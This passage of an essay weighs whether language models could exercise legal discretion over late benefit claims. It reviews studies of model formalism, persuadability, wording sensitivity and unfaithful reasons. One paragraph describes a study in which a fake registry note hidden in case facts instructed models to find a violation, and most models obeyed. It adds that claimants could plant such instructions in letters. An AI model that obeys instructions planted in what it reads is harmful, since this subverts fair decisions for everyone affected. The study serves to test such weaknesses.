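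Even in child protection, the studies did not measure everything relevant to a decision. Hospital records can show whether a child came to harm, but not whether sending an investigator into a particular family's home was proportionate. Koulu (2020), in *Proceduralizing control and discretion*, argues that human discretion brings proportionality and common sense to the law, and that people value an encounter in which they feel heard. Measures of predictive accuracy don't capture these benefits. Koulu also warns, however, that human oversight can become an "empty procedural shell". An official who never reads the claimant's letter provides none of these benefits.

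Software can also change what officials consider without their noticing. In experiments that Green reviews, risk scores led judges, law students and other participants to give risk more weight relative to other considerations. If the benefit software displayed a fraud score beside each late claim, officials would still make each decision, but they might think more about whether the claimant was honest and less about how ill they had been.

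An agency can measure how much software influences its officials even if it can't measure whether their decisions were right. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers who work with an algorithm, proposes assigning advisers to students at random to separate the effect of the advisers' discretion from that of the software. A benefits department could run a similar test on closed files. Suppose officials reconsider 200 late claims, and the software labels half of them "weak" at random. If the officials refuse 30 of the 100 unlabelled claims and 45 of the 100 labelled ones, the label is probably changing about 15 decisions in every hundred.

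## Could an AI model exercise the discretion instead?

A rule-based program can't weigh an excuse that nobody listed in advance, but a large language model can at least appear to. Given a letter about a house fire, it can compare the delay with the time needed to replace burned papers, consider the claimant's other troubles, and write a page of reasons for accepting the claim. The department would no longer need a menu of excuses in which the fire falls under "other".

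Software therefore no longer has to stop at a discretion point just because it has no rule to apply. The remaining questions are whether the model's answer would legally count as an exercise of the official's power, and whether a legislature should let it count.

A model that reads every letter comes closer than a menu to meeting Lord Reid's test in *British Oxygen*, because it can respond to anyone with something new to say. But unless legislation deems the model's decision to be the official's, the wrong decision-maker would still have decided. The majority in *Pintarich* also required a mental process, which a court may not find in software. The 2026 amendments to Australia's disability insurance law let a computer exercise discretion only where published circumstances settle the answer, so a model couldn't use them to weigh an unlisted excuse. A legislature could go further and treat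 a model's view of a late claim as an official's. Whether that would be wise depends partly on how well models judge.

### Do models judge as people do?

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a test that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. The test was a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that varied whether the file portrayed the defendant sympathetically and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not. Law students had responded the same way, but the judges had been influenced by sympathy and not by precedent. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make the model act more like the judges, but none worked.

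Posner later reported a second comparison, in which judges and AI models, including newer ones such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, decided which state's law governed a claim about a car accident. Judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the models applied the rules without a mistake, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. However, the researchers counted every departure from the law as an error. They accepted that when the law sets a flexible standard, a judge who departs from the surface reading may be using the latitude it gives. A perfect score is therefore good evidence that a model can apply rules, but weak evidence that it can exercise discretion.

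Decision-makers should ignore sympathy in some decisions but not in others. A defendant's likeable character has no bearing on whether a court followed precedent. But whether a claimant had "good reason" for a late claim depends mostly on how ill she was and what else she had to cope with.

*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) reports six experiments on this tension, covering about 50,000 decisions by three models, laypeople and legal professionals. People balanced the legal rule against the justice of the case. The models largely ignored justice when prompted to follow the law, and disregarded the rules when prompted to do justice. Asking them to consider sympathy or to predict what a judge would do made them somewhat less rigid, but still far more rigid than people.

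This gives whoever writes the prompt a lot of power. One sentence of instructions could determine whether the software accepts or refuses most late claims, much as the programmer's three-item menu did.

Some irrelevant reasons for sympathy also affect models' judgments. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) tested five models, including two versions of ChatGPT 5. They were more prone than people to the "virtuous victim" effect, the tendency to think better of people's morals because someone has wronged them. They were less prone to the halo effect, in which one good quality improves a person's whole reputation.

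### How close do newer models come to real decisions?

Katz and Zamir used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are no longer the best models. *JusticeAxis* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent ones on 128 real criminal cases. For each case, law professors and practising lawyers wrote three judgments. One followed the court's decision, one applied the statute regardless of the circumstances, and one relied on legal grounds that the record didn't support. The models received the evidence, possible statutes and comparable precedents, but not the outcome. The researchers then checked which of the three judgments each model's result was closest to.

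| Model | Closest to the court | Closest to the rigid judgment | Closest to the unsupported judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 94% | 5% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 91% | 5% | 4% |
| Grok 4.6 | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84% | 12% | 4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 55% | 15% | 30% |

GPT-5.6 reached a different result from the court in eight cases, and in seven of them it erred towards the rigid judgment. The other commercial models also erred more often towards rigidity, while Qwen, a smaller model that anyone can download, more often relied on unsupported grounds. So the formalism that Posner and Saran found still appears, but here it affected only a small share of the best model's decisions.

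These scores measure agreement with one court, and another court could lawfully have passed a different sentence on the same facts. The cases were over and their recordings were public, so the models' training data may have included some of them, although the researchers changed the names.

Benefit offices publish far less of their reasoning than criminal courts, so a model has less to learn from. *Street-Level AI* (2025) studied how caseworkers decide which homeless people should get help first, a setting closer to benefit offices than criminal courts are. Language models without special training for the task predicted the caseworkers' choices poorly. The paper concludes that the models lacked the caseworkers' unwritten expertise, but the caseworkers may also have been wrong in some of the cases where the models disagreed with them.

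When a right answer exists, models can do much better than professionals. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) hid a negotiated term in real contracts and asked readers to predict it from the rest. Experienced lawyers were right 59 per cent of the time and models 88 per cent. The models were almost perfect when the hidden term was commercially normal. When it was unusual, they were right only about 60 per cent of the time, though they still beat every group of people. But a legislature that grants a power to excuse late claims is mainly thinking of unusual cases, where the models' advantage in accuracy is least secure.

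### Does the answer depend on the wording?

Early models could favor different sides when asked the same legal question more than once, even on settings meant to remove randomness. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) found this in GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5, using questions drawn from real disputes.

Small changes of wording also changed the models' conclusions. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, put 138 insurance disputes to 15 models in nine different ways, for instance by asking whether a policy covered someone or whether it did *not* cover them. None of the phrasings reliably reproduced ordinary people's answers. These models are also old, and an agency can keep the wording of its own question the same, but it can't control how claimants word their letters.

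Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, measured how much good advocacy helps. They took 15 appeals on which the judges had split and had four models of differing skill write arguments for each side. They then asked 20 model set-ups, some of which used the same models, to decide. Their measure of persuadability is

persuadability = |*m*₁ − *m*₂| ÷ 2*n*

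where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the numbers of wins for two advocates and *n* is the number of trials. If one advocate wins 72 trials out of 100 and the other wins 28, the score is 44 ÷ 200, or 0.22. A score of zero means that the choice of advocate made no difference. Because each advocate argued for randomly chosen sides, a high score can't come from having better cases.

The better advocate typically won 58 to 71 per cent of the time. When GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro was the judge, the best advocate beat the worst in 66 to 79 per cent of trials, depending on the set-up.

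Some persuadability is desirable, because a judge whom no argument can move can't give a fair hearing. A low score can also be a bad sign, because a model that always favours the first argument it reads would score close to zero. But a model that is too easy to persuade would favour well-written claims. If two people each spent three weeks in hospital, the one with a friend who drafts good letters might be more likely to get paid. The size of this effect could be quite different for late claims, which have no opposing advocate. Human officials presumably respond to good letters too.

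### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

A model can write fluent reasons for a decision it reached in some other way. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, tested for this by keeping the facts of a case fixed and changing the law the model had to apply. In their example, prison staff read a detainee's private medical letters. That could easily violate the right to private life but doesn't obviously violate the ban on torture, so a model that uses the law it cites should usually reach different answers under the two laws.

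Across all the tests, the models named the correct legal authority in 67 to 100 per cent of their answers. But in cases from the European Court of Human Rights and the US Supreme Court, changing the authority changed the verdict only 30 to 77 per cent of the time. Some of the unchanged verdicts were probably right, because two laws can lead to the same result. Still, a correct citation did not reliably show that the law had influenced the answer.

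Sadhu and colleagues also hid a fake note from the court registry in the case facts, instructing the model to find a violation. Five models did so in 73 to 96 per cent of cases, though in some of these they would have found a violation without the note. A claimant could hide a similar instruction in a letter about a hospital stay. The models in this study were much smaller than the leading commercial ones, which may be less likely to follow such instructions.

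People's reasons aren't always reliable either. *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (2026) compared experts and models that assessed people for disability benefits. In both groups, decisions to grant the benefit were not significantly related to the assessor's own ratings of how well people functioned. Covilla points out that officials' stated reasons can also conceal political considerations.

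The duty to give reasons may achieve less with a model than with an official. Katz and Zamir found that having to give reasons affected people's decisions but had little effect on those of the models they tested. An official who starts to write "three weeks in hospital is not a good reason because" and can't finish the sentence may change her mind. If a model would reach the same result with or without giving reasons, the duty only adds an explanation to the decision. This objection applies to present technology, and it would be much weaker if researchers could show that a model's explanation matched how it reached the answer.

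### The case for letting a model decide

The simplest argument for using a model is speed. If an official needs 25 minutes to read a late claim properly and phone the claimant, 800 claims take 333 hours, or about 48 working days. A model could read all the letters in an afternoon, and it would read the last as thoroughly as the first. A quick decision matters a great deal to someone who can't pay the rent. But speed justifies using a model only if its decisions are already good enough.

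Consistency is the other main attraction. Katz and Zamir found far less random variation among the models' decisions than among people's. How much this matters depends on how inconsistent officials are, and some well-known statistics may overstate their inconsistency. Auerbach and Sobel (2026), in *Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents*, point out that US immigration judges often hear different kinds of asylum case, so a gap between two judges' approval rates may partly reflect their caseloads. Similar rates don't prove agreement either, because two judges who each grant half of their cases could agree about every case or about none.

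Auerbach and Sobel compared each judge with colleagues who could have received the same cases, using applications filed between 2007 and 2014. They found limited disparity and substantial potential agreement. The amount of agreement is partly an estimate because they could not observe two judges deciding the same application. Still, the finding suggests that replacing the judges with a model would remove less inconsistency than the extreme examples imply.

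The law may also leave room for models. Covilla argues that EU, US and Spanish law don't prohibit AI in discretionary decisions. The US part of this argument is now out of date, because it relied on an executive order by President Biden that President Trump revoked in January 2025. That order didn't expressly address handing over discretion anyway. Covilla's more useful contribution is to work out how three traditional duties would have to change:

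- **Care.** A person who handles an appeal would check the result against all the relevant facts, including those the system ignored.
- **Reasons.** For decisions that don't affect anyone's rights, it could be enough to explain the correlations the system used.
- **Judicial review.** A court would examine how the agency built and used the system, with help from an expert, and would look harder at off-the-shelf products than at systems made for the task.

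Covilla would still allow full automation only in narrow circumstances. The decision should involve a technical assessment rather than a choice of policy, and its result shouldn't harm the person's rights. A model could choose which fruit seller to inspect, but a person would have to impose the penalty. On this view, only an official could refuse a late claim, because refusal takes away money and the reason for the delay needs individual attention. Covilla bases these limits partly on a lack of evidence that AI performs as well as people in such decisions, so the limits would be harder to defend if that evidence appeared.

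Even in the fruit seller example, a model could do harm. If it kept sending inspectors to the same neighbourhood, shops there would receive most of the penalties, even though a person had signed each one.

### One view applied to everyone

A model's mistake, like a mistake in code, affects every similar claim. Suppose 20 officials share the 800 late claims equally, and 60 of the claimants were late because they were caring for a sick relative. An official who wrongly thinks this can never be a good reason will decide about three of those claims, while a model that makes the same mistake will decide all 60. Better models would make fewer such mistakes, but each remaining one would affect everyone in the same position.

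Greater accuracy doesn't help where the law allows more than one answer. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* tested whether five AI systems would advise breaking a contract for a better deal when the other side could receive full compensation. In the basic version, GPT-5 advised breaking it every time, while Claude Opus 4.1 did so in 3.9 per cent of cases. Neither model had misunderstood the facts, and the question left the choice open. A department picking one of them to decide late claims could be choosing between two policies without realising it.

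Models can also have a narrower range of opinion than the public. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), models tracked people's views of what is reasonable fairly well, but their answers varied much less than people's did. Using several models and sending their disagreements to an official would catch some problems, but not cases where all the models share a view that many conscientious officials would reject.

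A related objection is that a question may have no single right answer for a model to find, because the law has deliberately left several open. When Kevin Newsom, an American judge, asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping", he implicitly assumed that there was one correct answer and that a capable model could supply it. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) observes that most critics attack the second assumption. Better models would answer those critics, but they wouldn't resolve this objection.

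### Who answers for the decision?

A supervisor, a court or a parliamentary committee can ask an official why she refused a claim and hold her to her answer. If a model decides under a deeming provision, the head of the agency answers for the decision instead. The agency head can explain why the agency chose the model and how the agency tested it, but may not be able to explain why it refused a particular claim. Reliable explanations of the model's decisions would solve that problem, but a model still couldn't lose a promotion or feel ashamed of a careless refusal, as an official can.

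How much this protects people now is easy to overstate. Few junior officials face consequences for a harsh decision on a late form, and an agency head who had to defend 800 refusals might test a model more carefully than anyone currently checks the staff. But a person who makes a close decision can at least take part in an argument about it, and Posner would leave such decisions to a human "so we can argue about it".

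The same applies to the right to be heard. Suttle and Lillis trace it to the ideas that hearing from everyone affected helps a decision-maker get the answer right, and that fairness requires a hearing whether or not it helps. A more accurate model would weaken the first idea as a reason to insist on a human listener, but the second may still hold if part of what people want is for another person to understand what happened to them.

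In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the American law professor Aziz Huq considered several possible grounds for a right to have a human decide, including accuracy and people's interests in taking part and receiving reasons, and found that none justified it in general. He proposed a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead. A risk score is well calibrated if, for example, about 20 in every 100 defendants given a 20 per cent risk of missing court go on to miss it.

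Huq's criticism is fair when an official has ten minutes for a claimant's whole file, because that is not much of a hearing. His alternative suits decisions that depend on a prediction. It works less well for late claims, which have no later outcome to calibrate a model against. He also proposed it before language models could weigh excuses.

### Judges who could themselves be judged

Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson expected arguments about machine error to weaken as technology improved, so they looked for one that didn't depend on error. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), they argue that in a democracy, people who judge others should be open to judgement themselves. A juror could one day be a defendant. An official who refuses a late claim could lose her job, fall ill and file her own claim on day 41. Knowing this may make her more careful, but their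 argument doesn't depend on that. They hold that equals should judge one another, and deciding every claim perfectly would not make a model the claimant's equal.

This objection would therefore still apply however accurate models became. But it fits juries much better than government departments. An Australian minister who cancels someone's visa has to be a citizen, and so will never need a visa to stay in the country. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could reply that the minister is subject to other official decisions, such as tax assessments. But if being subject to *some* official decision is enough, the minister doesn't need to be able to imagine losing a visa, and much of the argument's appeal came from that kind of imagination. The objection also gives little weight to what claimants might want. Someone who has waited six weeks for an official might prefer a model's answer today, even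 if the model can never be ill or late.
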